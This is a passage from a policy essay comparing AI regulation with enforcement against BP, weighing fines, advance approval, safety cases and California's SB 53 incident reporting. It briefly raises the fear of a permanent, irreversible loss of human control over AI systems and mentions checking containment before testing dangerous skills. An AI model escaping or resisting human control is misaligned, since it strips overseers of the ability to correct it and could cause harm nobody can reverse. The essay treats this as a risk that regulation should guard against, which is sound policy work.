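Only a few companies train frontier models. That should make penalties work better, because a regulator could examine every developer every year, whereas OSHA could reach only a fraction of workplaces. When violations are likely to be detected, smaller fines are enough to deter them. But having so few companies also makes it harder to exclude one from government contracts. If a government depends on two or three suppliers, each of them can expect the protection that BP's fuel sales were thought to give it. Researchers will also never be able to measure which penalties work the way they did with thousands of factories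 and power plants.

AI systems also change much faster than refineries. The Alaska court took 13 months to rule on BP's probation. In that time, a developer might replace the model in question more than once, so a slow penalty could punish a company for a system it no longer runs. The pace of change is also the usual argument against detailed rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than such rules can. New York has tried to keep up by letting its regulator write new rules, while California's regulators can only recommend changes to the law's definitions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes.

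There have been few serious AI accidents to learn from. BP was wrongly reassured by the clean record of its Alaskan pipelines, and AI developers have a much shorter record. A company that can't estimate the chance of a disaster won't weigh a penalty for one correctly, which is a reason not to rely on fines. The same uncertainty is a problem for advance approval, because a regulator needs some basis for deciding that a model is safe enough. But software produces logs, and 19 published cases in one year are far more warning signs than MMS ever collected from BP.

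The last difference is the most important if it is real. The Macondo spill was enormous, but BP survived to pay for it and engineers eventually sealed the well. Some AI researchers fear harm that nobody could reverse, such as a permanent loss of control over AI systems. A company can't pay a fine larger than what it owns, and raising penalties for repeat violations is useless if the first serious violation does irreversible harm. People disagree widely about how likely such harm is, but it doesn't have to be very likely to make it unwise to rely only on penalties imposed afterwards.

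### Penalties alongside advance approval

Advance approval would require a developer to convince a regulator, before training, using or releasing a model, that it could control the model's dangers. The safety cases that Britain requires of offshore operators are the nearest equivalent in BP's industry. OpenAI has begun to write safety cases for its models and reviews each model before staff use and again before release, but it decides for itself whether they are good enough.

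The first objection to making this compulsory is that nobody knows enough yet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to gather the missing evidence, since developers design their own safeguards and the state checks what they report. This is a reasonable defence of a first law, but it would be more convincing if California had received a report of the Hugging Face attack, which is just the kind of evidence the law is supposed to produce.

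Requiring approval would also require enough qualified staff to evaluate the models. Without them, approval would add delay and little safety, and developers might come to rely on the approval, as the offshore regulator feared oil companies would. Delay would also harm people if it held back a useful medical or scientific tool.

The timing of approval also matters. Requiring it only at release would miss accidents during testing, while requiring it before training would mean asking developers to describe abilities that the model does not have yet and that they may not be able to predict. Approval in stages, with containment checked before a model is tested for dangerous skills, would partly solve these problems but would add work for a regulator that is already short of staff.

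These objections seem stronger against requiring approval for every model than against requiring it for only the few most dangerous steps. They also aren't a reason to rely on the present state fines, which would be too small in the worked example even if developers were certain to pay them.

Penalties would still be necessary under an approval system. BP let pipes corrode even under Britain's safety case rules, so somebody has to check that a company does what it promised and respond when it doesn't. Most failures will be small, such as a late report, a missed test or an overdue correction. Withdrawing approval for each one would be disproportionate, and a regulator with no other tool will probably do nothing, as MMS did. Penalties that rise with each failure, and with each day a fault remains, would give the regulator an option between doing nothing and withdrawing approval. The best evidence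 for escalating penalties comes from air pollution enforcement, and it also concerns frequent violations like these.

A developer that expects a fine for every incident it reveals will reveal fewer of them. SB 53 avoids this problem by penalising the failure to report an incident rather than the incident itself. BP's first felony in Alaska was likewise for reporting late.

Stronger rules are more likely to come from the states than from the federal government in the near future. California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development with what CBS News calls "speed limits" (*California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). A federal law that preempted state laws could remove those limits along with the existing penalties.
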